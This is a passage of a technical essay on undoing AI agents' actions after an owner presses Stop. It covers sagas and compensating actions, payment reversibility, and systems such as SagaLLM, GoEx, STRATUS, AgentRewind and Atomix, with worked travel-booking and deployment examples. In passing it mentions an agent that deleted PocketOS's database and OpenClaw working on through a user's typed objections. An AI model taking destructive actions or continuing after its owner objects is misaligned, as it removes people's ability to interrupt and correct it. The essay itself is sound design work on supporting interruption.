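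Running the compensating actions is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system works around the failure, for example by retrying the step or finding another courier, and completes the rest of the job. "Backward" refers to the direction through the list of steps, and going back through them doesn't guarantee a return to the earlier state. Colombo and Pace trace compensation to a 1973 proposal that treated it as a kind of forward recovery, because it uses new actions to repair the current state.

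A stop signal differs from the failures that sagas were designed for. When a courier is unavailable, the customer still wants either the book or a refund, and the shop is free to arrange either one. A person who presses Stop may have withdrawn permission for any further action, but finishing the order and undoing it both require further action. Test designers therefore have to decide whether clean-up counts as disobedience.

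### Why compensation is not restoration

A database can reverse an unfinished transaction without leaving evidence of the change or its reversal, which makes the effect restorable in the strict sense. A saga loses this property when it releases its locks after each step, because other people can then see the result and act on it.

Colombo and Pace describe two transfers in which account A receives 100 euros and then sends 90 to account B. Suppose A started with nothing, the first transfer was an agent's mistake, and the agent's owner gets the 100 euros back after the second transfer. A is then 90 euros overdrawn. To avoid this, the owner would also have to reverse the second transfer, taking money from B, who had nothing to do with the mistake and may have already spent it.

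In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) analyze mathematically how to undo a transaction after another transaction has read its results. They call such a transaction "externalized". Compensation cancels it but leaves the later transactions in place, and guarantees only that the database ends in a consistent state. That state may differ from the one the database would have reached if the first transaction had never happened.

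Their everyday example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. The purchase may already have caused the shop to order more stock from its supplier and to add the customer to a mailing list. The shop must decide whether to cancel the supplier order, whether to keep the customer on the list, and whether to give a refund or only store credit. These decisions depend on the shop's policy and cannot be derived from the database. Two shops could therefore complete the same compensating action and leave their customers in different positions.

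Whether a payment counts as reversed also depends on what is compared. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers, points out that reversing a bank transaction leaves two transfers on record but the same balance as before. Someone who cares about the balance would call the payment fully undone, while someone who needs a clean bank statement for a mortgage application would not. The site also treats phoning a customer to ask them to ignore a letter as compensation, though this works only if the customer has not yet acted on the letter.

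Restoring an old copy of the data, as Railway did for PocketOS, does not solve the problem. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for designers of cloud software, also warns that this can overwrite newer changes. Designers can reduce the damage in advance by having the software mark a record as provisional until the saga ends, which Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls a semantic lock. For example, other programs can still see a hotel booking marked "pending", but are designed not to rely on it.

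### The step after which a saga can only go forward

Some steps have no acceptable compensating action. Microsoft calls the point of no return in a saga the pivot, and the steps before it are compensable. Once the pivot succeeds, the system can reach a consistent state only by completing the remaining steps, so the designer has to make those steps safe to retry until they succeed.

Suppose an agent buys a non-refundable air ticket and then has to enter the passenger's passport details. The purchase is the pivot. If the agent stops before entering the details, the passenger has a ticket that still can't be refunded and may be unusable. The owner can still forbid the remaining step, because the job needs that step but reaching the pivot doesn't authorize the agent to take it.

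Microsoft therefore advises designers to place irreversible steps after all the critical checks. This also helps with stops, because the later the pivot comes, the longer the owner can interrupt the job and still have it reversed. An agent could hold a refundable room and confirm the dates with the traveller before buying the ticket. This ordering can't fully protect a job with two irreversible purchases, because one has to come first, and a stop between them leaves the owner with half of what they need.

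### A stop between the charge and the hotel

Suppose a travel agency's AI agent sells a customer a weekend trip for €750. The agent has to book a flight for €400 (T₁), charge the customer's card (T₂), and reserve a hotel room for €300 (T₃), with the agency paying the airline and the hotel. The card processor keeps €10 of the charge even if the agency later refunds it, and the airline keeps €100 if the agency cancels the ticket. The agency's owner presses Stop after the charge has gone through but before the agent has contacted the hotel.

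| | Freeze at once | Compensate backwards | Finish forwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions after the stop | None | Refund the customer, then cancel the flight | Reserve the hotel |
| What the customer has paid | €750 | Nothing | €750 |
| What the customer has | A flight but no room | No trip | A flight and a room |
| Agency's cash compared with the start | €340 up | €110 down | €40 up |
| What the agency still owes | A room, or money in place of it | Nothing | Nothing beyond the trip it sold |

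Freezing leaves the agency with the most cash, but only because it has taken money for a room that it has not reserved. A simple count of effects also favours freezing. The stop prevented the only remaining effect, the hotel reservation, so halt completeness is 100 per cent. But stopping after two acceptable steps left the customer with half a trip, a problem that finishing the plan would have avoided.

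The best course depends on why the owner pressed Stop, and a bare stop signal doesn't include the reason. If the agent had the wrong dates, reserving a room for those dates adds to the damage, and paying €110 to undo the sale is probably worth it. If the owner only wanted to restart the computer, cancelling the flight loses a good booking, and the fare may have risen by the time anyone rebooks.

Microsoft discusses a similar case, in which a customer has booked three flights but cannot get a room at the chosen hotel. Offering another hotel is better than automatically cancelling the flights, and the customer should decide. The same reasoning supports freezing first and then asking the owner whether to go back or forward. But outside conditions can change during a freeze. If the airline's cancellation charge rises to the full fare at midnight, going back costs the agency €110 before midnight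 and €410 after. An owner who has gone home for the evening may never see the cheaper option.

A stop that arrives during the charge is harder to handle than one that arrives just after it. In the standard design that Colombo and Pace describe, the system stores a compensating action only after its step has completed successfully, because compensation is meant for finished steps and does not repair interrupted ones. A charge still in progress therefore has no stored refund. If the bank has taken the money but the confirmation has not yet reached the agent, doing nothing leaves the customer €750 short. If the charge failed, refunding €750 gives away the agency's money. The clean-up program has to check with the card processor whether the charge went through before it issues a refund or leaves things as they are.

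### How the type of payment changes the result

"Charges a card" can mean either authorisation or capture. In an authorisation, the customer's bank sets the amount aside. The money moves only at capture, when the merchant later collects it. Other payment methods also differ in who can reverse a payment once it is under way.

| Payment at the time of the stop | Who can reverse it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
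| Card authorisation, not yet captured | The merchant can release the hold, and an uncollected hold eventually lapses | Close to restorable, though the customer had less to spend in the meantime |
| Captured card payment | The merchant can refund it, or the customer can dispute it through the card's issuer on certain grounds | Compensable, often with fees and a delay |
| Bank debit, which the payee collects from the payer's account | The payee can refund it, and many schemes also let the payer's bank claim the money back for a time | Compensable while the claim period lasts |
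| Wire transfer that the bank has already sent | The payer can ask for the money back, but usually needs the recipient to agree | Irreversible if the recipient refuses or has disappeared |
| Cryptocurrency transfer that the network has confirmed | Only whoever controls the receiving address can send the money back | Irreversible without that person's cooperation |

Time limits on disputes and claims depend on the payment scheme and the country, and often on whether the payer is a consumer and whether they authorised the payment. A grader therefore needs the deadline for each payment and can't assign one undo window to all card payments or all bank debits. A dispute filed before the deadline may still fail.

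In the travel example, using an authorisation would make going backwards slightly cheaper. The agency would release the hold and lose only the airline's €100, assuming the processor charges nothing for an uncollected hold. Freezing would become much more expensive, because if the hold lapsed while the agency waited for instructions, the customer would have paid nothing and the agency would have lost €400 on a flight booked in the customer's name. The most reversible type of payment thus produces the worst frozen state, because the hold can expire while the booking remains.

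The direction of the payment also matters. The travel agency received the customer's money, so it can send the same amount back whatever method the customer used. If its agent had instead wired €300 to a fraudulent hotel, the agency would depend on the banks and the fraudster to get the money back. It can therefore be much easier to undo what an agent did if it only collects payments than if it makes them, even with the same payment tool.

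Even a successful return can leave some loss, such as the processing fee that Colombo and Pace mention for a reversed bank transfer. A refund also takes time to arrive. If the customer's rent payment bounces in the meantime, refunding the full €750 does not cover the bank's charge for the bounced payment.

### SagaLLM brings the pattern to language-model agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents. Its software sits between an application and the framework that coordinates the application's agents. It keeps three kinds of records outside the models: the application's data, a log of each operation (with its inputs, results and compensating action), and a graph of which operations depend on which. After a failure, the software uses the graph to work out what to compensate.

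Their design example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of $5,000. The saga's five steps book the flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and the flight home. Each compensating action is a cancellation under the supplier's policy, with any fees that apply. The software saves confirmation numbers, prices and cancellation deadlines for use in a later clean-up. After the cancellations, the agents replan only the affected part of the trip.

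Chang and Geng's guarantee that a failed workflow makes a "coherently compensated return to the original state" is worded too strongly, because in this example a traveller who has paid cancellation fees is not back in that state. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) sets a more cautious standard for agent systems. It requires a failed job's "recoverable" effects to be rolled back or compensated, which allows for effects that nobody can recover.

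In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems, not on real bookings through the travel system. They compared it with Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 working alone. Two of the problems introduced a disruption partway through. In one of these, a family has to be home for Thanksgiving dinner at six, and the father's flight is then delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's new schedule left the oven unattended, halved the drive time from the airport and moved dinner to 6:30, although its instructions ruled out all three.

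The other disruption is closer to what happens after a stop. Pat, a driver who has to collect two wedding guests from Boston's airport, arrives there at 12:40, and at 1:00 an accident triples travel times around it. DeepSeek R1's revised schedule had Pat leaving for the airport at 1:00, as if the earlier drive had never happened. An agent that made the same mistake during a clean-up might try to cancel a flight it had never booked, or overlook one it had booked. SagaLLM guards against this by keeping completed actions in a log that replanning cannot alter.

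Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, although they also describe o1's schedule as feasible but imprecise. They present individual schedules and a comparison with ratings such as "Always" and "Guaranteed", but no success rates over repeated runs. The "compensation" in these problems was revising a timetable, so the results do not show how well the software would recover a payment or cancel a room. The models are also old, and newer ones may keep better track of what has already happened.

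Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, later tested an adaptation of SagaLLM's list of compensating actions on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They used six models, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and company. Compared with using no safety layer, the adaptation raised the average task score in 7 of the 18 combinations and lowered it in the other 11. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 0.35 to 0.44. The two models that scored highest without a safety layer did worse with the adaptation for all three companies.

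These scores measure how well the agents completed their tasks, so a drop does not mean the adaptation failed to prevent harm. Kang and colleagues also caution that they did not validate the adaptation as a reproduction of SagaLLM. The results still suggest that adding a saga layer to a capable agent can make it worse at ordinary work, which an operator would have to weigh against easier recovery after a rare stop.

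### How compensation itself can fail

A compensating action is another request to an outside service, which may be down or refuse it. Microsoft advises designers to record the progress of a clean-up so it can resume where it failed, and to make each step idempotent, which means that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. If the refund step were not idempotent, a refund that succeeded but returned an error would go out again on the next attempt, and the travel agency would lose another €750. If retries keep failing, the system should alert a person and provide the details.

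The order of the clean-up determines who bears the loss if it fails halfway. The travel agency refunds the customer before it cancels the flight. If the cancellation then fails, the customer has a free ticket and the agency has lost €410, which is worse than any result in the table. If the agency cancelled first and the refund failed, the customer would have neither the trip nor the €750. Microsoft allows steps to be undone out of strict reverse order, for instance to deal first with the data where an inconsistency would do the most harm. An agency that prioritizes its customers would still refund them before cancelling the flight.

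An owner can also leave the clean-up half-finished by pressing Stop again. Korth and colleagues require a compensating transaction to finish once it has begun, and they provide no way to abort it. That rule makes sense for a database, but it conflicts with letting a person interrupt an agent at any time. An owner needs to be able to halt a clean-up that is going wrong, for example by cancelling other customers' bookings. A reasonable compromise might be to let the owner pause between compensating actions and to show what each pause would leave unfinished.

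Some ways of stopping an agent also disable its clean-up. If the owner revokes the agent's credential for the card processor, the agent can't make more charges, but it can't issue the refund either. Issuing it then requires a separate program with its own credential, limited to refunds and cancellations. If the owner kills the process, any list of compensating actions held only in its memory is lost. Microsoft's reference design avoids this by writing each compensating action to a database as soon as the step it compensates for succeeds.

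A clean-up can also come too late because the saga has already succeeded. Colombo and Pace describe a standard life cycle in which the system discards the stored compensating actions once the job is complete. If the owner presses Stop one second after the hotel confirms, the agency may still be able to cancel everything, but the software no longer has the instructions to do it. Microsoft's guidance, however, provides for a customer who cancels a completed job. For an agent, it would be safer to keep the compensating actions, including the Cₙ that the original guarantee does not need, until the last undo window has closed.

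Some effects, such as an outsider having read a confidential email, have no useful compensating action. A saga cannot hold an email back, as *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out, because it acts only after a step has taken effect.

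## GoEx and STRATUS: agent runtimes that undo their own actions

A saga needs a compensating action for every step, and a designer usually writes these in advance. This is practical for a travel agency with three kinds of booking, but much harder for an agent that writes its own commands and can call thousands of web services. In *GOEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early alternative in which the language model writes the undo as well as the action. Their software, GoEx, is a runtime, the part of a harness that carries out the model's actions.

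Patil and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code that will produce it. GoEx therefore lets the agent act first, and the user then keeps the result or undoes it. This is sensible only if mistakes do little lasting damage, so GoEx pairs undo with damage confinement, which limits the harm from actions that can't be undone.

### How GoEx reverses web requests, database changes and file changes

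Agents use most online services by sending web requests, such as a request to post a Slack message. When a user wants to reverse a request, GoEx looks for a matching reverse request in a table. If the table has none, the model writes one, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe their philosophy as "we allow the LLM to be wrong at most once", and accept that a first attempt is not guaranteed to work.

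One wrong attempt can still do new damage, such as deleting the wrong messages. The table also has to match requests on more than their names. "Delete message" does not reliably reverse "send message", because the delete request may include the number of messages to remove. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the requests in it. That guarantee covers the request but not all of its effects. For example, a colleague may read a Slack message before it is deleted.

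Relying on the model for the undo is awkward after a stop, because an owner who stopped the agent for misbehaving may need the same model to write the reverse request. Even when developers supply the reverse functions, GoEx leaves the model to choose among them. For deleted emails, Patil and colleagues suggest saving a local copy before each deletion, which is simpler and avoids this problem. The owner could then recover the messages even if the agent had emptied the trash.

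GoEx offers two ways to undo a database change. In the first, the model uses the original command and a description of the database's structure to write a command that reverses the change. The original change takes effect immediately, and other users can keep working. In the second, GoEx makes the change inside a transaction and leaves the transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change. The database can then guarantee a return to the earlier state, but keeping the transaction open causes the long waits that sagas were designed to avoid.

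If a stop signal arrives before the user has decided whether to keep a change, and the change is still in an open transaction, a rollback removes it before anyone else has seen it. A reversal command, like a saga's compensating action, runs after others could have seen the change.

GoEx tests a model-written reversal before the user relies on it. The test runs in a container, an isolated environment where mistakes do not affect the real system. Copying a large database into the container would take a lot of resources, so the model writes a miniature version instead. GoEx runs the command and then the reversal on the miniature, and reports the outcome to the user.

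A small test database can hide a fault that the test should find. Suppose an agent raises every price below €10 to €10. The model writes a test database with a single product at €8, and a reversal that changes prices of €10 to €8. The test passes. But in the real shop, a product that used to cost €3 and one that had always cost €10 would both end up at €8. The reversal cannot work because nobody saved the old prices. Rolling back an open transaction would have restored all of them.

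For files, the more dependable method uses Git, a program that records successive versions of a folder. The alternative is again a reversal written by the model. GoEx tests this reversal on a copy of the real folder, which gives better evidence than a miniature, and compares the contents before and after. The model also writes this comparison, which may cover every file's contents or only the file names, depending on the operation. Comparing only names would miss a file that the agent overwrote and the undo failed to restore.

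### Damage confinement where no undo exists

Git tracks changes only inside the folder where it was set up, so GoEx keeps the agent inside that folder. This is one form of damage confinement, which Patil and colleagues present as a way for users to express how much risk they accept. For example, a user might tolerate an agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but not want it to deal with their bank.

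For online services, GoEx confines an agent through credentials. It keeps the user's credentials on their device and releases only those a task seems to need. Permissions can also cover only part of a service, so a user could let an agent read email but not send it.

GoEx chooses credentials crudely, by searching the user's prompt for the names of services. For a request to send a Slack message, it releases the Slack credential but not the bank credential. It would also release the Slack credential for "email Ana, but don't mention this on Slack", and it would find no service in "tell the team I'm running late". Developers can replace the search with a better method.

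Even perfectly matching services to the prompt leaves many mistakes possible. In Patil and colleagues' main example, a user asks an assistant to send an important email to their boss, and the assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. The task requires the email credential, so matching would not prevent this, though it would prevent the assistant from making a bank payment. That restriction would still hold if a stop signal failed, and unlike an undo, it does not depend on anyone noticing the problem in time.

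GoEx has working software, but Patil and colleagues report no measured recovery rate, so it is unknown how often the model's reversals work, or how often one passes the container test and then fails on the real system. Today's models would probably write better reversals than the models of 2024, but they still could not recover information that nobody saved. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey from November, describes a newer recovery system that also needs a suitable reverse operation to exist, and sometimes gets one from a language model.

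Researchers have since begun to measure recovery separately from task success. *UndoBench* (2026) does this for tool-using agents, and found severe duplicate effects when a service's confirmation was lost. The travel agency's repeated refund would be one such duplicate.

### STRATUS and its no-worse-than-before rule

GoEx tests each undo separately, whereas *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) checks the whole system after a group of actions. STRATUS is designed to repair cloud services, which are online programs that run on large groups of computers. An agent that tries to fix an outage can easily make it worse, and Chen and colleagues see this as a main barrier to using agents for such work. Their rule, transactional no-regression, is that a repair must not leave the system worse than it was before.

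STRATUS divides the work among four agents. One detects failures and another diagnoses them, and neither can change anything. A third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes repairs that fail.

To decide whether a repair has failed, STRATUS needs a measure of how badly the system is doing. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

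where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. If the whole system is down, μ is infinite. This "system severity" describes the condition of everything at once, not how bad a single effect is.

Each repair then follows three steps:

1. STRATUS records the current state as a checkpoint.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. STRATUS measures the system severity again. If it is no higher than at the checkpoint, the repair stays in place, which is called a commit. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, STRATUS aborts the repair and the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

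To make the third step possible, STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, each with the earlier state of whatever it changed. The undo agent reverses the latest change first, as in a saga. Because no model decides what to reverse, this method is better suited than GoEx's model-written reversals to cases where the owner no longer trusts the model.

The underlying platform, Kubernetes, which many companies use to run cloud services, also makes changes easier to undo. It works from a description of the desired setup, such as "three copies of the search program", and keeps adjusting the system until it matches. Restoring the old description therefore often restores the old setup.

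STRATUS tries to keep the agent from doing anything the stack cannot reverse. It blocks some destructive commands, such as deleting a namespace (a named section of the system that may hold many programs). It makes others reversible, for instance by moving a file to backup storage when the agent asks to delete it. Chen and colleagues concede that these rules may not catch every destructive command.

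The no-regression guarantee follows from the commit rule. Suppose the system severity is 15 when STRATUS detects a failure. A repair that commits leaves it at 15 or lower, and a repair that aborts returns it to 15. The next repair starts from the resulting severity, so the system can't end up above 15 however many attempts fail.

The proof assumes that undo restores the checkpoint exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. Either assumption may fail in practice. Chen and colleagues say exact restoration is difficult when programs hold their own data or interact with outside systems. An engineer who adjusts the same service by hand during a repair could break the second assumption, and the undo might then erase the engineer's work.

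### What happens in the middle of a repair

The guarantee covers the state after each repair but not the states during it. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with made-up severity values, and three sets of them appear here.

| Repair | At the checkpoint | Midway | After the last command | Decision | Final system severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12 | 18 | 9 | Commit | 9 |
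| Install a new version of a program | 15 | 22 | 11 | Commit | 11 |
| Install a faulty version | 15 | 24 | 30 | Abort and undo | 15 |

Chen and colleagues call the intermediate values "hidden" because the other agents do not see them. But customers may get errors while the faulty version is in place, and the undo does not reverse a failed purchase or a missed deadline. In another illustration, the agent makes its first change at 14:10:19 and the undo agent reverses it at 14:16:01, so the change is live for almost six minutes.

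Suppose the owner presses Stop during this period, midway through moving work off the machine. Freezing leaves the system's severity at 18, undoing the repair returns it to 12, and finishing would bring it down to 9. As with the half-booked trip, taking no further action can leave things in the worst state. The checkpoint at least gives the owner a known state to return to. However, Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on failed repairs, not on repairs that a person interrupted. Killing the whole program would also stop the undo agent, just as it would stop a saga's clean-up.

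### How much undo helped

Chen and colleagues evaluated STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which create faults in small working cloud systems. With GPT-4o as its model, STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 faults in AIOpsLab, while the next best agent repaired 6. In ITBench it repaired 9 of 18 (50 per cent), compared with a success rate of 9.2 per cent for the benchmark's own agent. But STRATUS was slower, averaging 812 seconds per AIOpsLab problem, compared with 223 for the next best agent.

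They then removed parts of STRATUS to see which ones mattered.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Undoes a failed repair, then tries again | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Tries again without undoing | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Makes only one attempt | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

In AIOpsLab, retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first undid the failed repair. Chen and colleagues say that failed repairs damage the system further, so each new attempt starts with the system in a worse state. In ITBench, undo did not change the number of repairs. STRATUS cleared the fault in eight of those problems by restarting programs, which Chen and colleagues say may not work on real faults.

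The AIOpsLab result is the better evidence for undo, but it comes from only 13 problems, run at the setting that makes the model's replies most predictable. At four settings that make replies more random, the full system's success rate was between 33.3 and 56.4 per cent, below the headline 69.2 per cent but above the 23.1 per cent for retrying without undo. Newer models may also get more repairs right the first time and so need undo less often.

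Neither benchmark measures how completely the undo restored the system. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a newer benchmark, notes that AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards. A repair that deleted a day's orders could pass that test. Chen and colleagues warn that ITBench may miss side effects that trigger no alert. STRATUS's commit rule has the same weakness, because a loss that raises no alert, breaks no service commitment and disables no machine adds nothing to μ.

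One AIOpsLab problem shows why a grader needs more than one kind of check. A service was running the wrong program file, and 115 of 117 test requests failed even though all of its components appeared healthy. STRATUS caught the problem because it sends test requests as well as checking components. After it replaced the file, none of 120 requests failed. Both checks would still miss a service that responds normally but puts the wrong price on every invoice.

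Kang and colleagues object that STRATUS gives only a yes-or-no verdict, and that people can inspect the recovery path only after the event. The yes-or-no verdict is a real limitation, because a repair that adds one alert gets the same verdict as one that crashes the whole system. The late inspection matters less to a grader, who also works after the event.

The evidence for STRATUS also comes only from benchmarks. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review from November, there are reports of four other cloud operations systems being used on live services, but each report comes from the company that built the agent.

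### What rolling back a deployment leaves behind

Many of the changes that such agents make are deployments, which replace one version of a program with another. A rollback puts the old version back. In a "blue/green" deployment, the old version keeps running beside the new one for a set time, which engineers choose. *re:Invent 2025*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains that a single action during this undo window sends all traffic back to the old version. In guidance on moving systems to its cloud, AWS describes this kind of rollback as almost instant and free of data loss, but only for services that keep no data of their own.

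Suppose an agent is installing a new checkout program on a shop's ten servers, and the owner presses Stop after the fourth. Each of those four servers has handled 50 orders and charged too much tax. A rollback restores the old program on all four, but 200 customers still have incorrect receipts. The shop can correct the receipts and refund the difference, so these effects are compensable. If the new program also showed customers one another's addresses, the rollback would prevent further disclosure but couldn't undo the disclosures that had already happened.

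STRATUS's measure would miss most of this, because the wrong receipts and disclosed addresses are outside the system it measures. After the rollback, all the servers are healthy and any alerts have cleared, so the system severity is back at its starting level.

Data in a new format can make the rollback itself harmful. In AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri gives the example of a new version that compresses the data it saves. The old version cannot decompress that data, so it fails when it tries to read it. If the shop's new program had saved its orders this way, the restored old program could not open the 200 new orders. Engineers might be able to convert them, but until then, rolling back could cause more trouble than leaving the new program in place.

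Amazon's engineers avoid this by splitting the change into two deployments. The first makes every server able to read both formats while still writing the old one. The second makes the servers write the new format. Engineers can safely undo the second deployment because the version before it can read both formats. They cannot then undo the first, because the original version cannot read the new data. They therefore usually wait a few days between the two deployments in case they need to return to the original version.

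Freezing a deployment halfway can cause trouble even if both versions work well on their own. Pokkunuri describes servers that signal each other every five seconds to show they are working. A new version increases the interval to ten seconds. A server on the old version then receives no signal for more than five seconds, treats the other server as failed, and closes the connection. The problem normally lasts only as long as the deployment, but if a stop leaves half of the servers on each version, it continues until someone finishes the deployment or rolls it back.

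A rollback button is therefore weak evidence that a deployment is restorable. A rehearsed rollback is better evidence. Amazon's engineers rehearse by installing a new version on about half of the servers in a test environment, then on all of them, and then rolling it back. The test environment has to resemble the real one. One test missed a fault because each service had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran together.

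### AgentRewind restores the agent's memory as well as its files

After a rollback, the conversation an agent works from may still describe the undone changes as if they were in place. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by saving the conversation and the working folder together each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point, restore both to it, and continue with a note about what went wrong.

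GPT-5.4 succeeded on 62.2 per cent of 82 long engineering tasks without AgentRewind and 87.8 per cent with it. This suggests that undo can still help models much newer than GPT-4o. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the conversation but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9 per cent, lower than without any rewinding. The agent was working from an old conversation in a folder that still contained its later changes. An owner could create the same mismatch after a stop by reopening an earlier conversation without restoring the files.

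AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared it with other recent recovery systems and found that none removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached such services. Restoring an agent can add to these effects. Wang and colleagues cite a security study in which agents made payments twice after returning to a checkpoint. A restored agent may also word its request slightly differently the second time, so the service treats it as a new one. A grader therefore has to count the effects of the recovery as well as those of the original actions.

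### How a grader could use the two designs

With GoEx's container test, a grader can measure reversibility instead of guessing it from a tool's name. The grader runs the agent's action and its undo on a copy of the real data, then compares the result with the original. If the agent moved ten files and the undo returns nine of them unchanged, the grader can record nine out of ten for that action and identify the file that wasn't restored. The grader should write the comparison independently of the model, because a model that misunderstood the action may make the same mistake in the test. Testing on a copy can't show whether an outsider has read a message.

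The agent's credentials limit how much damage it can do through actions that can't be undone. If the agent had no way to access a bank account, the grader can rule out payments even when the logs are incomplete. But the grader has to consider every credential the agent could reach, including stray ones like the key in the PocketOS case.

STRATUS's comparison of system states can reveal damage missing from the agent's own log, but combining everything into one severity score can hide it. Suppose each alert counts 1 and each unhealthy machine counts 3. A repair that clears four alerts but disables one machine lowers the severity from 4 to 3, so STRATUS would commit it. A grader who compared alerts and machines separately would see the new fault.

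The result also depends on which state the grader compares against. In the repair that moves work off a machine, suppose the owner presses Stop when system severity is 18 and the undo agent then returns it to 12. That is 6 points better than at the stop and the same as before the repair began, but 3 points worse than in a control run without the stop, where the repair would have finished at 9. Only the comparison with the control run shows that the stop prevented a useful repair.

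## Atomix: holding back emails until a task is settled

Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix, software that holds an email back until the agent's task has succeeded or failed. If the task fails, Atomix discards the email. GoEx, STRATUS and AgentRewind instead undo changes that have already taken effect, which is too late for an email that someone has read, even if a correction follows.

### Why a thirty-second delay is not enough

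Some email programs already hold messages briefly before sending them. Gmail users can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds (Google, *Send or unsend Gmail messages*), after which they cannot recall the message (University of Michigan, *Recall an Email with Undo Send*).

Half a minute is enough for a person who spots a wrong address just after clicking "Send", but an agent's owner often needs longer. Yue's typed objections to OpenClaw spanned two minutes, even though she was watching. The cancellation period also starts when the agent sends the message, so it can run out while the agent is still working on a later step that will fail. An agent that sends mail through an API may get no delay at all, just as there was none when an agent deleted PocketOS's database.

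Wrapping the agent's work in a database transaction doesn't solve the problem either. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that such a transaction covers only the agents' shared data. Aborting it doesn't recall any email that a tool has already sent.

### How Atomix handles a tool call

Each tool in Atomix has an adapter, a short piece of code that sits between the agent and the tool. The adapter identifies what a call affects, such as one hotel booking, and may include a way to undo that effect. It also assigns the effect to a class that determines when the call runs.

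| Class | Examples | When the agent makes the call | If the task commits | If the task aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A database change, a refundable booking | The call runs at once | The effect stays | A compensating action runs |
| Bufferable | A write to a local file | The call waits, and the agent gets a "staged" reply | The call runs | Atomix discards the call |
| Irreversible | An email, a bank transfer | The call waits, and the agent gets a "queued" reply | The call runs | Atomix discards the call |

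Calls that should succeed or fail together form a transaction. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, and then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the reservations go through immediately, so the agent receives real booking details, but holds the email until the task is settled. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

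Two conditions have to hold before the email can go out. The program that coordinates the agents must first seal the transaction, after which no more calls can join it. Atomix then checks that no earlier work on the same resources is unfinished. Each transaction T has a number e(T) that gives its place in the order of work, and each resource r has a marker, frontier(r), that moves up as earlier work on it finishes. The transaction can commit only if

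frontier(r) ≥ e(T)

for every resource r that it has read or may change. Suppose transaction 7 is changing a customer's hotel dates and transaction 8 will email those dates to the customer. The marker for the booking cannot reach 8 until transaction 7 has finished, so the email waits. If transaction 8 read the old dates, Atomix aborts it and tries again with the new ones.

Atomix does not check whether an email makes sense, but developers can add a final check, for instance that the amount in a payment reminder matches the invoice. Mohammadi and colleagues tried 22 invalid actions, and Atomix committed all of them without such a check and none with it. So an agent that writes wrong amounts into payment reminders would still send them if nobody intervened and no check covered amounts.

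Holding a message also prevents the agent from getting a reply to it, so a task that depends on a reply has to span at least two transactions. Outsiders can see the reversible calls from the start. For example, an airline may email the customer a confirmation as soon as the agent books the flight, and Atomix has no control over that email.

### Labels for what an abort leaves behind

When a transaction aborts or only partly commits, Atomix labels the outcome of its effects.

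| Label | Meaning | Example from a travel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The compensating action succeeded | The hotel cancels the room without charge |
| Leaked | An irreversible effect went out before the decision to abort | The customer has already received the confirmation |
| Unresolved | The compensating action failed, did not exist or left a cost | The airline keeps €100 of the fare |
| Partial commit | One held effect went out, and a later one failed despite repeated attempts | The customer's email went out, but the hotel's did not |

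This is nearly a ready-made record of a stop's residue, meaning whatever remains of an effect after every attempt to undo or compensate for it. But the labels don't include severity. A leaked appointment reminder gets the same label as a leaked list of patients, and "unresolved" covers both a €100 fee and a booking that nobody managed to cancel. A grader would also need the time of each release, because an email sent a minute before the owner pressed Stop may count as leaked but is not a post-stop effect.

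Mohammadi and colleagues tested the labels by deliberately making compensating actions fail, at rates of up to 30 per cent. Atomix correctly distinguished clean from unresolved outcomes in all 1,800 trials. With the labelling switched off, the software reported 36 of 600 transactions as clean when they had left effects behind. The test did not cover the other two labels. It also relied on these deliberate failures, so it is weak evidence of how Atomix would label a cancellation that a hotel confirms but never carries out.

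### The sending experiment

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the hold by running a workflow that sent messages to a real receiving server, which kept a permanent record of what arrived. They tested each method on 500 sends that should not have gone out, 100 for each of five reasons to abort. In the "discarded plan" trials, the agent pursued several plans at once, and the email belonged to one that was not chosen.

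| Method | Tool failure | Timeout | Veto by a final check | Outdated data | Discarded plan | Leaks out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saga compensation | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
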